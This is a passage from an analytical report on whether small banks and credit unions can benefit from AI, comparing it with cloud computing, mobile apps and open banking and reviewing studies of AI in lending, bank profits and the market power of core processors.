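Customers choose a bank partly for its app, but they don't know or care where it keeps its servers. This makes cloud computing a closer precedent than banking apps for AI that works behind the scenes. It is also the clearest earlier case of a technology that small firms could rent instead of buying. The best evidence on cloud computing comes from factories.

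Jin and McElheran (2025), in *Economies Before Scale*, used confidential Census Bureau records on more than 26,000 US manufacturing plants a year from 2006 to 2014. They separated spending on outside computer services, such as data storage and processing, from investment in computers the plant owned. They compared plants up to five years old with older ones, adjusting for staff, materials, energy and other equipment.

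Among young plants, doubling spending on rented computing was associated with about 0.5% more sales from the same inputs. The average young plant had sales of $30 million and spent around $20,000 a year on outside computer services, so another $20,000 was associated with roughly $150,000 in extra sales. Older plants got little or no benefit from renting, and by age 11 the benefit was indistinguishable from zero.

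Young plants that rented more computing were also more likely to survive. About 14.7% of young plants closed each year. Among those that spent about 2.7 times the average on rented computing, the risk was 4.9% lower, at about 14%. The same proportional increase in owned computers was associated with a 4.6% higher risk of closing. Equipment loses about a third of its value every year, and a young plant that buys it cannot get the money back if orders stop coming. Among older plants, owning computers was associated with a 10% lower risk of closing.

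This result is less encouraging for small institutions that rent AI than it looks, because Jin and McElheran found more support for uncertainty as the reason young plants gained than for small size or a shortage of money. Managers of a new plant don't yet know what customers will want, so they benefit from being able to change the plant's computing month by month. Even old plants gained from renting in industries where business was unpredictable. A credit union founded in 1955 with 40 employees is small but not young, and its members' need for car loans changes little from year to year.

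Uncertainty about AI itself may still give such a credit union a reason to rent AI rather than build it. AI prices are falling so fast that a model built today could be poor value within a year. This extends Jin and McElheran's finding beyond what they tested, since they measured uncertainty in sales and production rather than in technology.

There are two other reasons for caution. About 70% of the young plants belonged to firms with several plants, so many had an established parent company to help them. The survey question also covers computer services of every kind, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of the cloud. Still, young plants gained from renting only after 2009, about when cloud services became good enough for ordinary businesses, which fits the cloud explanation but doesn't prove it.

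The weakest assumption is that plants which rented more did not differ in other ways that raised their sales. Jin and McElheran tried several methods to rule out such differences. Most gave an effect between one and four times as large as the simple comparison, but the one based on the number of nearby data-service companies gave an effect more than 50 times as large. That is hard to believe as an average for all young plants, and they suggest it may reflect an unusually strong response among plants that need a nearby supplier. The direction of the effect seems sound, but its size is much less certain.

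British evidence supports the same conclusion. ITIF (2019) summarized a study by DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis that covered 2008 to 2015 and used the arrival of fast broadband, which firms needed to use the cloud. Young firms that adopted cloud services had 13% more annual employment growth than similar firms still waiting for a good enough connection. The comparison assumes that broadband did not help firms in other ways, such as making it easier to sell online. It also concerns young firms, so the same doubt remains about old, small ones.

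### Open banking and fintech lenders

Apps and cloud computing gave small banks tools, but not access to other banks' data. A bank that handles a bakery's card payments sees the bakery's takings every day. Another lender sees only what the bakery chooses to put on the application form, and must worry that the bakery is applying because its own bank refused. To protect itself, that lender charges more or refuses the loan. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2025) describe such customer data as fundamental to relationship banking in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*.

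Open banking lets customers tell their bank to send their records to a rival. Babina and colleagues counted 49 countries that had adopted such policies by early 2024. Using British records, they found that open banking helped small firms start borrowing from fintech lenders and gave consumers access to credit and financial advice. An earlier draft by Babina, Buchak and Gornall (2022) estimated that venture capital investment in fintech companies rose 50% after a country adopted such a policy, with larger effects where the policy was more comprehensive.

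The 50% increase comes from comparing investment before and after countries adopted open banking. The weakest assumption in this comparison is that investment would not have risen anyway. Babina and colleagues found that countries where consumers trust fintech companies were more likely to adopt open banking, and that trust would attract investors even without the policy. The British loan records have a similar weakness, because a firm that agrees to share its data is probably already looking for a loan.

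Open banking is more likely to help a community bank that has few accounts to lose. Suppose a bank holds the accounts of 5% of the businesses in its town. Open banking exposes it to more competition for those customers, but also lets it see the records of any of the other 95% that apply for a loan. On those numbers, the bank should gain. But it needs software that can base a lending decision on two years of transactions at another bank, and fintech lenders specialize in that. The British evidence shows fintech lenders winning new borrowers but does not show small banks doing so.

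Sharing data for credit may also hurt some borrowers. In Babina and colleagues' model, it increases competition but raises prices for customers who are costly to serve and for those who prefer to keep their records private. A lender may take a refusal to share as a bad sign.

Commercial banks also spent more on information technology, especially software, when fintech lenders entered the market, and large banks increased their spending most (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). In the study's data, software is associated with a better ability to process hard information, while communication equipment is associated with producing and passing on soft information. A policy meant to open the market to newcomers could therefore prompt the biggest banks to improve the systems in which small banks are weakest.

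The United States has moved slowly toward open banking. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides for customers' access to their financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not propose a detailed rule until October 2023 (International Center for Law & Economics, 2024). The bureau issued a final rule a year later and reopened it in 2025. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsidered it. Britain's experience is therefore a poor guide to what American community banks have faced so far.

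### How AI compares with these technologies

Three factors affect how far these precedents apply to AI: whether a small institution can rent the technology, whether the technology improves with the institution's own data, and how much the institution must reorganize to benefit. AI for drafting documents and AI for credit scoring differ so much on all three that they need separate rows.

| Technology | Can a small bank rent it? | Does it improve with the bank's own data? | Does it need reorganization? |
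|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile app | Yes, from a software supplier | Very little | Some, as customers stop visiting branches |
| Cloud computing | Yes | No | Some, mostly in how staff use and share files |
| AI drafting assistant | Yes, for about $20 a month per person | A little, if it can consult the bank's past documents | Little to begin, much more to save money |
| AI credit scoring | Partly, through a supplier's model | A great deal | Yes, in how staff approve and review loans |

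Small banks fell behind even though they could rent banking apps from outside suppliers. Koont found that 60% of public banks mentioned outside suppliers of digital technology in their 2022 annual reports, and that the descriptions of more than 800 banking apps opened with the same sentence apart from the name. The apps that small banks rented had fewer features than those of national banks. The suppliers' prices also favored larger banks. Fiserv, one of the largest suppliers, tells investors that it usually charges a price per unit that is either fixed or falls with volume, and sometimes a monthly minimum. If the minimum were $5,000 and the price were $1 per user, a bank with 1,000 users would pay $5 per user, while a bank with 50,000 would pay $1.

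Rented AI should disadvantage small institutions less than banking apps did in one respect. National banks had better apps from the start, but a credit union can rent the same AI model as a national bank. Any advantage for the large bank then has to come from what it adds to the model.

How fast customers react will depend on whether they notice the difference AI makes. Depositors notice when their bank has no app, but they can't tell whether an analyst or a machine summarized their tax returns. A bank without an AI drafting assistant will therefore lose customers only if rivals use the money they save with AI to offer better rates. If national banks use AI to approve small-business loans in five minutes or to answer the phone properly at midnight, customers will notice, and the history of mobile banking will be a better guide to how they react.

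The earlier technologies are least useful for judging the effect of data. Neither an app nor a rented server gets much better when a bank has more loan records. These technologies therefore do not directly test the feedback loop in which more customers lead to better predictions, and they may understate the advantage that large lenders will have in AI credit scoring. Haendler's results suggest how the loop might also work in reverse, with fewer customers leading to worse predictions. When small banks lost deposits, they also lost account records that helped them judge local businesses. The share of their business loans that had stopped accruing interest fell by about a third, probably because the banks had become warier of risky borrowers. But a bank that has lost deposits also has less money to lend, and her tests cannot fully separate the two explanations.

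How much a bank benefits from a technology depends partly on how well it reorganizes around it. Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing* uses the economists' term "co-invention" for the process in which users make a technology more valuable by adapting both it and themselves. Banks seem to differ in how well they do this. Community Banking Connections' *The Evolution of the Community Bank Business Model Series* cites a 2018 Florida International University study in which the median bank's inflation-adjusted technology spending had doubled since 2000 among both small and large banks. For similar proportional investment, large banks had bigger improvements in efficiency, profit margins and market value. This correlation may arise because well-run banks both grow large and spend wisely, but it suggests that small banks need to do more than buy the same technology.

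A small bank has fewer departments to persuade, which should make it quicker to change, but it has more trouble turning saved hours into saved money. If AI cuts a commercial loan review from ten hours to one and a half, a bank that does 50 reviews a year saves 425 hours, about a fifth of one full-time job. That is too little to eliminate a position, so the bank gains only if the analyst has other useful work to do. A bank that does 5,000 reviews a year saves about 21 full-time jobs and can reduce its staff by leaving vacancies unfilled.

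Banks that were slow to adopt mobile banking lost deposits, which began moving within about a year of each improvement in local networks. Yet in 2019, 11 years after Apple opened its app store, a fifth of US banks still had no app. AI could spread through small institutions much faster because a first subscription costs so little. But a bank that does nothing more ambitious until customers start leaving will have less money and fewer records with which to catch up.

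## What AI has done to output, lending and profits

The effects of phone apps and cloud computing are only indirect evidence of how AI will affect small institutions, but researchers have begun to measure AI's effects directly. The most reliable results come from randomized experiments, which assign AI by chance, so better-managed organizations are no more likely to get it. So far, the experiments on small organizations have been outside banking.

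### Experiments with small businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, from poultry farms to internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Half got free use of a WhatsApp adviser built on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got a written guide to running a small business, in case receiving any kind of help made owners think harder about their work. Four fifths of the owners had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

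Otis and colleagues found no detectable average effect on revenue and profit over the next two months. Businesses that had performed above the median before the experiment did about 15% better with the adviser, while those below the median did about 8% worse (nearly 10% in the later journal version). The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. If the adviser had no effect, a loss that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and a gain that large about 7% of the time.

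Stronger and weaker performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Among weaker performers, 39% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Following such advice can reduce profit. A shop that buys an item for 80 cents and sells 100 of them at $1 makes $20, but if it cuts the price to 90 cents, it must sell 200 to make the same. Stronger performers more often found something specific to their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a sideline in renting out gaming accessories. Otis and colleagues looked for this explanation after seeing the results, so it is less certain than the results.

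All 640 businesses were small, so the experiment shows that equal access to AI can produce unequal results even without a difference in size. An AI adviser might help a well-run credit union but lead a struggling one into a price war. Today's models give better advice than GPT-4 did, which should reduce the harm, but someone still has to choose which suggestions to follow. Unlike a one-year-old car wash, a credit union also has a board and examiners who might stop a bad idea.

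In a newer experiment, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, showed some of 515 high-growth startups how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. The experiment therefore tested the effect of knowing where to use AI, which Buteau, in *AI Adoption Fails When Firms Cannot Map It to Work*, contrasts with mere access to the tools. The startups that saw the examples found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others.

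The revenue figure is probably a poor guide to how a typical startup fared, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. If nine of ten firms stay at $100,000 in revenue and the tenth grows from $100,000 to $1 million, average revenue rises 1.9-fold. Community banks are unlikely to have such outliers, since a bank cannot increase its lending tenfold in a year without much new capital.

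Startups that saw the examples also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, although their demand for labor did not change. This result does not apply to credit unions, which cannot sell shares and need capital for a different reason. A startup needs capital mainly to pay for its work until customers do, whereas a credit union needs it because regulators require net worth in proportion to assets, and AI does not change that ratio. The more useful lesson for small lenders is that examples from other firms cost little to share and, in this experiment, made a large difference.

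Large firms can also run such experiments on themselves. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a large online retailer tested seven uses of generative AI on randomly chosen users, leaving prices and everything else unchanged. The effect on sales ranged from nothing to 16.3%. The tests had between 30,000 and 13 million subjects. The average US credit union has about 34,000 members, so it would need nearly all of them for even the smallest test. A national bank can test several uses and keep the ones that work, while a credit union has to rely on its own judgment or its supplier's.

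### Trials inside banks

No known experiment has randomly given AI to some banks or credit unions and not others. The closest experiments each took place within a single institution. Marsal and Perkowski (2025), in *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*, randomly gave AI to staff at Slovakia's central bank and found large improvements in the quality and efficiency of their work, but a central bank does not compete for customers.

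Three registered trials involve commercial lending or business customers. In *Generative AI and Productivity in the Global South*, researchers matched a commercial bank's branches into 40 pairs and gave an AI tool to loan officers in one branch of each pair. The trial runs from September 2026 to the end of 2027 and will measure loan performance and the officers' output. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (2026) covers more than 700 relationship managers at a global bank in Mexico and Spain. All of them have AI, but only some receive training in how to use it. In *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, researchers plan to train an assistant on a bank's past loans and let randomly chosen loan officers consult it.

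These trials should show how much AI adds to a loan officer's work, but not how large a bank must be to profit from it, because head office pays once for the contract, the data work and the compliance checks, whichever branches get the tool. Measuring that would require randomizing whole institutions, which is difficult. Suppose 200 credit unions took part, half of them received AI, and return on assets had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points across credit unions. The difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of about 8.5 basis points, so researchers would probably miss a saving of 5 basis points. They could improve their chances of detecting it by comparing each credit union with its own past results, or by counting the hours staff spend on a particular task.

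More evidence on small firms in general is coming. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Adoption in SMEs* describes a randomized trial that offers small and medium-sized firms either AI tools or help using them. The help is more relevant to the costs that small lenders face, since model access is already cheap.

### AI and lending to distant businesses

Economists have no experiments on banks, so they compare banks that chose AI with banks that did not. The main US study of this kind, *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* (Piao, Wang and Weng, 2025), linked banks' confidential answers to a Census Bureau technology survey with their loans to small businesses. Banks that made more use of AI lent significantly more to distant borrowers, about whom a bank usually has little soft information, and had fewer defaults among them.

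Piao and colleagues have since revised the study, and two of its best-known results have changed.

| | First version, 2025 | Revised version, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks using AI | 14% in 2017, 43% in 2019 | 11% on average from 2017 to 2022 |
| Lending to distant borrowers | Higher at banks with more AI | Higher at banks with more AI |
| Defaults among distant borrowers | Lower | Lower |
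| Interest rates for distant borrowers | Lower | Higher |
| Where the effect on lending is strongest | Poorer areas and areas with fewer banks | Counties with tighter credit and more minority-owned small businesses |

The first version's abstract, which was still on the Census Bureau's website in February 2026, reports a jump in AI use from 14% to 43%. That is hard to reconcile with the revised abstract's average of 11% over six years. If both were right, AI use would have averaged only about 2% in the other four years. The definition of AI use or the sample of banks has almost certainly changed. The 11% average is also easier to believe, given how few firms of any kind reported using AI in the Census Bureau's later surveys.

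The reversal on interest rates matters more for competition. In September 2025, Williams (2025) told bankers in *How AI provides an edge in lending* that banks with more AI charged distant borrowers less. The revised result is that they charged more. A lender that charges less can take good customers from the local bank, while one that charges more will mostly attract businesses that the local bank has turned down or that value a quick answer. The revised result makes AI look less threatening to a community bank's existing customer base and more profitable for the banks that use it. Suppose AI reduces a bank's expected loss on a loan from 1.5% to 1% a year. If the bank cuts its rate by half a percentage point, the borrower gets the whole benefit, but if it raises the rate by half a point, its margin improves by a full point.

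In both versions, cloud systems, other software and hardware had no similar effect on distant lending. That counts against the idea that AI adoption is merely a sign of banks that readily adopt technology. It does not rule out reverse causation, since a bank that has already decided to lend across the country may buy AI to help it do so.

In the first version, Piao and colleagues tried to address this problem by using each bank's closeness to AI suppliers as an instrumental variable, meaning something that makes a bank more likely to use AI but is not otherwise connected to its lending. A bank close to a supplier might hear about its products earlier and get more help installing them. If banks near suppliers lend farther away, and location affects lending only through AI, then AI must be causing the more distant lending.

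To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose banks near AI suppliers are 10 percentage points more likely to use AI than other banks, and the share of their loans that goes to distant borrowers is 2 points higher. Only a tenth of the nearby banks use AI because of their location, so those banks must account for the whole 2 points. The implied effect of AI on their share of distant loans is 2 divided by 0.1, or 20 points.

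The method's weak point is its assumption that a bank's location affects its lending only through AI. Technology suppliers tend to be in large, prosperous cities with many graduates and many rival lenders. A bank there may lend elsewhere because local competition is fierce, or because its business customers have branches in other states. If that accounts for 1 of the 2 points in the example, the true effect of AI is 10 points, so a small flaw in the instrument produces a large error in the result. The first abstract described AI's effect as likely causal based on this method. The revised abstract omits both the instrument and that conclusion, so it seems safest to treat the finding as a strong association.

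The data also end in 2022, so they mostly cover predictive AI. Closeness to a supplier would be a poor instrument for adoption of generative AI, because a bank in rural Nebraska can rent it as easily as one in San Francisco.

### Reaching out and being reached

The spread of distant lending is both an opportunity and a threat for a community bank. If 20 counties have one community bank each, and AI lets every bank judge borrowers in all 20, each bank gains 19 new markets and 19 new rivals. The number of borrowers stays the same, so the banks as a group gain only if they reach previously unserved businesses. Borrowers gain more, because each now has 20 possible lenders instead of one.

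The outcome is worse for small banks if only some of them adopt AI. A bank without AI faces the new rivals but gains no new markets, and in the revised figures about nine in ten banks were in that position. Piao and colleagues found the strongest effect in counties where credit was tight, so much of the distant lending may have gone to businesses that local banks were not serving anyway. Local banks would then lose less, although some of those businesses would eventually have become good customers.

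Credit unions have less to gain than banks from lending to more distant borrowers, because the law limits their membership, business lending and interest rates. If lenders recover the cost of AI partly by charging higher rates on distant loans, as the revised study implies, a credit union already charging close to the maximum rate could not do the same. Banks from elsewhere face no equivalent limit when they lend to its members.

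The study fits at least part of the prediction that AI turns soft information into hard information. It shows that banks with more AI lend from farther away without more defaults, but not that the large banks among them are taking borrowers from small ones, which is the other half of the prediction.

### AI and long-standing borrowers

Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, examined what happens to a bank's existing customers when it adopts AI. They used Italian loan records from 2019 and 2020, covering 124 banks and about 171,000 firms, and a Bank of Italy survey that asked banks whether and when they had begun using AI to judge borrowers.

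Nine of the 124 banks were using AI in this way at the beginning of 2019, and five more started during the next two years. The adopters were disproportionately large. In December 2019, banks with AI held €455 billion of loans, about 38% of the total. A bank at the 75th percentile of size was about 35% more likely to use AI than one at the median, which Gambacorta and colleagues attribute partly to high fixed costs.

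To separate the bank's behavior from the borrower's needs, the researchers compared loans from different banks to the same firm in the same quarter. If a furniture maker borrows from one bank with AI and one without, any change in the furniture maker's fortunes affects both loans. The researchers used the length of a bank's relationship with a firm as a measure of how much soft information the bank had gathered.

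In normal times, the longer a firm had been with a bank that didn't use AI, the higher the interest rate it paid on term loans and the more slowly its credit grew, probably because other lenders knew too little about the firm to make it a good offer. Banks with AI exploited long relationships less. For a relationship of the same length, credit from a bank with AI grew at least 1.2% more and carried a lower interest rate.

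When Covid-19 struck, banks without AI began to favor their long-standing customers with more credit and lower rates, while banks with AI did not significantly change how they treated theirs. As a result, the two kinds of bank offered old customers similar terms during the crisis. Firms with longer relationships received about 5% more in term loans during 2020, but only about 2% more if half their borrowing came from a main lender that used AI. Firms with longer relationships also invested more and spent more on labor during the crisis, and having a main lender with AI reduced those benefits only slightly.

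A long relationship with a traditional bank therefore works a little like insurance. Suppose a business with a $200,000 loan pays an extra 0.1% a year for nine good years, or $1,800, and the bank returns that money through a lower rate in one bad year. If a lender with AI wins the business during the good years, the traditional bank never collects the $1,800 and cannot afford to be generous later. AI could therefore weaken the support that small banks give in a crisis, even though the small banks have not changed. Gambacorta and colleagues found no strong evidence that firms were sorting themselves between traditional banks and those using AI, so if this process exists, it had not gone far by 2020.

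The study left out firms that borrowed from only one bank, because it needed at least two loans to compare. That removed more than a third of the observations, and the excluded firms are the most likely to depend on a single local banker. The method removes anything about a bank that affects all its borrowers equally, but large banks may treat old customers differently than small banks do, regardless of AI. Since AI was concentrated at large banks, some of its apparent effect could be an effect of bank size. The Covid-19 crisis is also an unusual test because government loan guarantees were heavily used in 2020.

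### Did generative AI halve small banks' profits?

The most alarming estimate for small banks is in *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026), which reports that adopting generative AI reduced return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) by 517 basis points at smaller US banks and by 129 at larger ones. The average return in the paper's data was 10.8%, so the smaller banks would have lost nearly half their profit.

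Kikuchi used synthetic difference-in-differences, which compares adopters with a weighted average of banks that did not adopt AI. The weights are chosen so that the average's past profits moved in parallel with the adopters' profits, and any gap that opens after adoption is treated as the effect of AI. The method is respectable, but it needs enough adopters for chance differences between them to average out. Kikuchi began with 809 institutions and ended with ten adopters, six small and four large, which he compared with 36 other banks.

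With six banks, a few unrelated events can produce the whole result. If returns fell by 15.5 percentage points at two of them and didn't change at the other four, the average would fall by 517 basis points. Kikuchi dates adoption to 2023, when rising interest rates were squeezing many banks and Silicon Valley Bank failed. The difference between the small and large banks is barely statistically significant by the usual tests, which are unreliable with so few cases.

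It is also unclear whether the ten banks had adopted generative AI. Kikuchi counted a bank as an adopter if its securities filings contained any of several terms. These include "ChatGPT" and "large language model", but also "robo-advisor" and "digital transformation", which banks were using long before ChatGPT. This method could count a bank as an adopter because it warned investors about competitors' AI, and would miss a bank that used AI every day without mentioning it. Kikuchi reports similar results when he excludes standard risk warnings, which partly answers this objection.

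Return on assets at the smaller adopters fell by 59 basis points, a drop that is hard to explain by the cost of AI. At a bank with $5.8 billion in assets, the median in Kikuchi's data, it would be about $35 million a year. The drop is also nearly ten times the 6.2 basis points in the illustrative budget for a $300 million credit union, even though a credit union that small would be expected to pay more relative to its size.

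Kikuchi's third hypothesis was that large banks would suffer more, because they have to fit AI into many old and incompatible systems. When small banks turned out to suffer more, he attributed it to economies of scale. Both explanations are reasonable, but the result doesn't support a theory that could have explained either outcome.

Kikuchi's quarter-by-quarter results raise another problem. He explains that the gap between the adopters and their comparison group should be close to zero before adoption, but the adopters were already falling behind. In the quarter when they first mentioned AI, their return on assets improved by about 40 basis points relative to the quarter before. Kikuchi interprets this pattern as a dip during preparation followed by a recovery, but it is hard to reconcile with his main finding that adoption caused returns to fall.

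Kikuchi's study would cover few of the institutions that matter here even if it were sound. It leaves out credit unions, which have no shareholders. It defines "small" banks as the bottom three quarters of those that file with the securities regulator, and a quarter of its observations are for banks with more than $18.4 billion in assets. The small group could therefore include banks well above the usual $10 billion limit for a community bank. AI may well cost small banks more in proportion to their size, as the compliance surveys suggest, but Kikuchi's figures add almost no evidence for this.

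### What bankers report about savings and jobs

Banks expect AI to cut expenses and raise revenue, and larger banks expect slightly more of both. In a survey of 73 US banks by the investment firm D.A. Davidson, banks on average expected AI to reduce expenses by 4.5% to 5% and raise revenue by 2.5% to 3% over the next two to three years (S&P Global, 2026). Banks with more than $50 billion in assets expected a 5.6% cut in expenses and 3.1% more revenue.

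If these expectations are right, AI would save even a fairly small institution more than it costs. The $300 million credit union in the earlier budget spends $9 million a year on overhead, so a 4.75% saving would be worth about $430,000, more than twice the $185,000 its AI would cost. A bank that saved 5.6% would still have an advantage, but only of about 2.6 basis points of assets if its overhead were also 3% of assets. However, the survey covers banks, and a credit union with 50 employees may find fewer tasks to automate.

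So far these savings are mostly hopes. Only 11% of the banks surveyed, or about eight, thought cost savings from AI were measurable. About 42% were giving individual employees AI tools, whose effects are especially hard to trace in a bank's accounts. If a loan officer saves four hours a week and spends them calling customers, the bank's expenses stay the same. Any benefit appears later as more loans, and the bank cannot easily tell which loans it would have made anyway.

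Few banks have cut jobs because of AI. Georgia CEO's *Bank Executives Cite Economy, Cybersecurity Risks as Top Concerns* (2026) describes an April 2026 survey by IntraFi, a financial services company, of executives at 409 banks. Over the previous three years, 87% had kept or increased their staff. Only 4% gave automation or greater use of technology as a reason for cuts, which is about two banks if the percentage refers to those that had reduced staff, or 16 if it refers to all the banks surveyed. 70% expected AI to have little effect on staffing over the next three years, and 27% expected it to reduce jobs.

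A bank would struggle to cut its expenses by 5% without spending less on staff. Pay and benefits make up 54% of overhead at community banking organizations, so if they stay the same, everything else has to fall by about 11%. AI does not make buildings, insurance and software contracts that much cheaper. The D.A. Davidson analysts expect banks to use AI to avoid hiring back-office staff and to spend much of the savings on employees who bring in revenue. A growing bank can do this without dismissing anyone, but a credit union with flat membership has no new positions to leave unfilled. It would have to wait for employees to retire or find them work that members will pay for.

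## Shared suppliers and cooperative networks

A credit union that cannot cut its payroll can still spend less on AI by sharing the fixed costs with other institutions. Suppose a fraud detection system costs $10 million a year to develop and run. A supplier with 7,400 clients could cover that by charging each about $1,350 a year, which a credit union with ten employees could afford. Small US institutions already buy their basic software this way, and in parts of Europe cooperative banks own the supplier. But institutions that share a supplier depend on it, and it may overcharge them, improve its products slowly or have outages.

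### The three largest core processors

A core processor's software keeps the official record of every account at a bank or credit union. When a member withdraws $50, the software checks the balance, deducts the money and updates the books. It also handles loans and customer records, and the company that supplies it often sells the institution payment processing and customer support too. Three companies supply most of the market, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Market structure of core banking services providers*. The table shows the percentage of institutions each company served in surveys of banks in 2022 and credit unions in 2020.

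| Core processor | Banks | Credit unions |
|---|---|---|
| Fiserv | 42% | 31% |
| Jack Henry | 21% | 12% |
| FIS | 9% | 3% |
| Combined | 72% | 46% |

The OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025) applies the bank figure to all depository institutions. This overstates the three companies' reach, because credit unions have more suppliers to choose from, including some that serve only credit unions. If every institution counts equally, the three companies alone contribute nearly 2,300 points to the HHI for core processors serving banks and about 1,100 to the HHI for those serving credit unions. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

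A bank may have fewer options than the table suggests, because the suppliers partly specialize by size. FIS mainly serves large and mid-sized banks, and Jack Henry mainly serves small ones. Newer companies offer more modern systems, but Fiserv bought one of the most prominent, Finxact, in 2022. In *It will take more than an AI wand*, Vigna (2026) blames the competitive structure of the business for challengers' trouble winning clients from the big three.

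### Why banks rarely switch

In a 2022 survey by the American Bankers Association (ABA), 61% of banks had used the same core processor for more than ten years, and another 20% had used theirs for five to ten. Yet 46% of the banks that used one of the three largest processors were dissatisfied with it, compared with 27% of those that used a smaller one. The combination of long relationships and widespread dissatisfaction suggests that leaving is hard.

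To switch, a bank has to copy every account, loan and standing payment into the new system, test the results, reconnect its app and card network, and retrain its staff. It may also owe the old supplier a "deconversion" fee for handing over the records and a penalty for ending the contract early. Suppose all this costs a $300 million credit union $1 million, about half a year's profit at the median return, and the new supplier saves it $120,000 a year. The switch would take more than eight years to pay for itself. Bankers told the OCC that a rival supplier will sometimes cover part of the exit cost, though it presumably wants a long contract in return. Conversions can also be slow enough to delay acquisitions and other plans, according to comment letters summarized in PYMNTS's *FinTechs and Community Banks Tell OCC to Open the Data Pipes*.

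The contracts can run to hundreds of pages, and a small bank may struggle to work out when its contract ends. Some give the processor sole ownership of every modification to the core software. Suppliers have relaxed some terms. The Kansas City Fed notes that in 2020 FIS began offering certain community banks and credit unions a flat monthly subscription with no minimum term and no exclusivity.

The survey gives little evidence that processors serve their smallest clients worst, although those clients have the least bargaining power. Nearly 80% of banks with more than $5 billion in assets were dissatisfied with their processor or neutral about it, compared with about 40% of banks with less than $500 million. Small banks may expect less of their software, or larger banks may have a better idea of what they are missing.

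### Who controls the data

A bank owns its customer records, but its core processor stores them and can make them hard to use. Bankers told the OCC about fees for retrieving their own data, incomplete or outdated file formats, and limits on connecting other companies' products. Banks and fintech companies that wrote to the OCC called the processors a "bottleneck", according to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Urge OCC to Increase Scrutiny of Core Service Providers* (2026).

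A bank's core processor can influence whose AI the bank buys by charging to connect outside products. Suppose an outside company's fraud tool costs $30,000 a year and prevents $70,000 in losses, while the processor's own tool costs the same and prevents $50,000. The bank would gain $40,000 from the outside tool and $20,000 from the processor's. If the processor charges $25,000 a year to connect the outside tool, the bank would gain only $15,000 from it and do better with the less effective product. In a 2020 ABA survey, more than half of banks cited fees for connecting outside products as one of the most problematic terms in their contracts. Fewer did in 2022, but these fees were still one of the three most common complaints.

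Bank examiners may add to the problem. According to American Banker's *Banks say core provider power needs to be checked*, the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), a trade association, told the OCC that examiners scrutinize banks that work with newer technology companies more closely than banks that stay with established suppliers. If so, a bank that picks the outside fraud tool also takes on more compliance work.

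Several community banks, however, told the OCC that their processor keeps data in up-to-date formats and lets other companies' products connect with few restrictions.

Fiserv defended its size to the OCC by writing that it spreads development costs over thousands of institutions, which gives community banks the digital services of a big bank, and that its price per account has been falling. Even so, its monthly minimums can leave small clients paying more per customer than large ones. A few community banks also told the Kansas City Fed that small institutions may pay as much as large ones to install a new service, though there were too few interviews to establish how common such charges are.

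### Can a general AI license free a small bank?

By July 2026, each of the three big core processors had chosen an AI company. Fiserv picked OpenAI, FIS picked Anthropic and Jack Henry picked Google, according to *Jack Henry is using Google AI to defend 7,400 institutions* (Pape, 2026). ICBA said that partnering with core processors is "the most practical, and often the only, path forward" for community banks that want to use AI responsibly.

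Revell argues in *It's time for community banks to break free of 'core' limitations* that community banks don't have to get AI through their core processors. The processors rent AI from companies that will also sell it directly to a bank, so a bank can buy its own license and build its own tools. Revell says bank employees can build them without programming experience by describing what they want in ordinary language, but accepts that a bank still needs a core processor for transactions. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, has also said that AI could help community lenders compete on more equal terms, according to American Banker's *OCC's Gould fleshes out goals for core provider review*.

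Much of this disagreement is about different tasks. An employee with a general AI license can summarize a new regulation or check a loan file without involving the core processor. ABA Banking Journal reported that banks in the ABA's 2026 survey were prioritizing this kind of work, including document review, compliance testing and internal communications. But a model that blocks suspicious card payments has to check each payment before it goes through, so it needs a live connection to the bank's transaction systems. The portfolio analysis that Revell recommends also needs records from the core system, though a monthly file may be enough.

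Revell's point that anyone can rent the same model also helps explain why the processors are hard to replace. Their advantage comes from their connection to live accounts and from the transactions of thousands of clients, which a credit union doesn't get by licensing a model. Revell also says little about the work of checking what employees build. In the illustrative budget for a $300 million credit union, the largest item was $65,000 for half of a coordinator's time, and a credit union that builds more of its own tools will probably need more of that time.

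The bankers' warning to the ABA that avoiding AI would make them more dependent on vendors is plausible. As suppliers build AI into core systems, a bank where nobody understands the technology will struggle to judge the products or negotiate their prices. Bankers expect this, but nobody has measured it. A test would compare banks that have their own AI licenses with similar banks that do not, to see which negotiate better terms or switch suppliers more often. For now, a license seems more likely to improve a small bank's bargaining position somewhat than to free the bank from its processor.

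Regulators have begun to put more pressure on core providers. On September 11, 2026, the three federal bank regulators and the NCUA issued a statement on how they will supervise these companies, alongside proposed guidance on checking suppliers. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports the regulators' complaint that core providers are sometimes not transparent with banks and can disrupt banks' checks on them. Better information would help a bank negotiate, but it would not make switching much cheaper. *Community Banks' Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can't Replace* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that an exit plan is of little use to a bank that cannot leave its provider.

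### Services that credit unions own together

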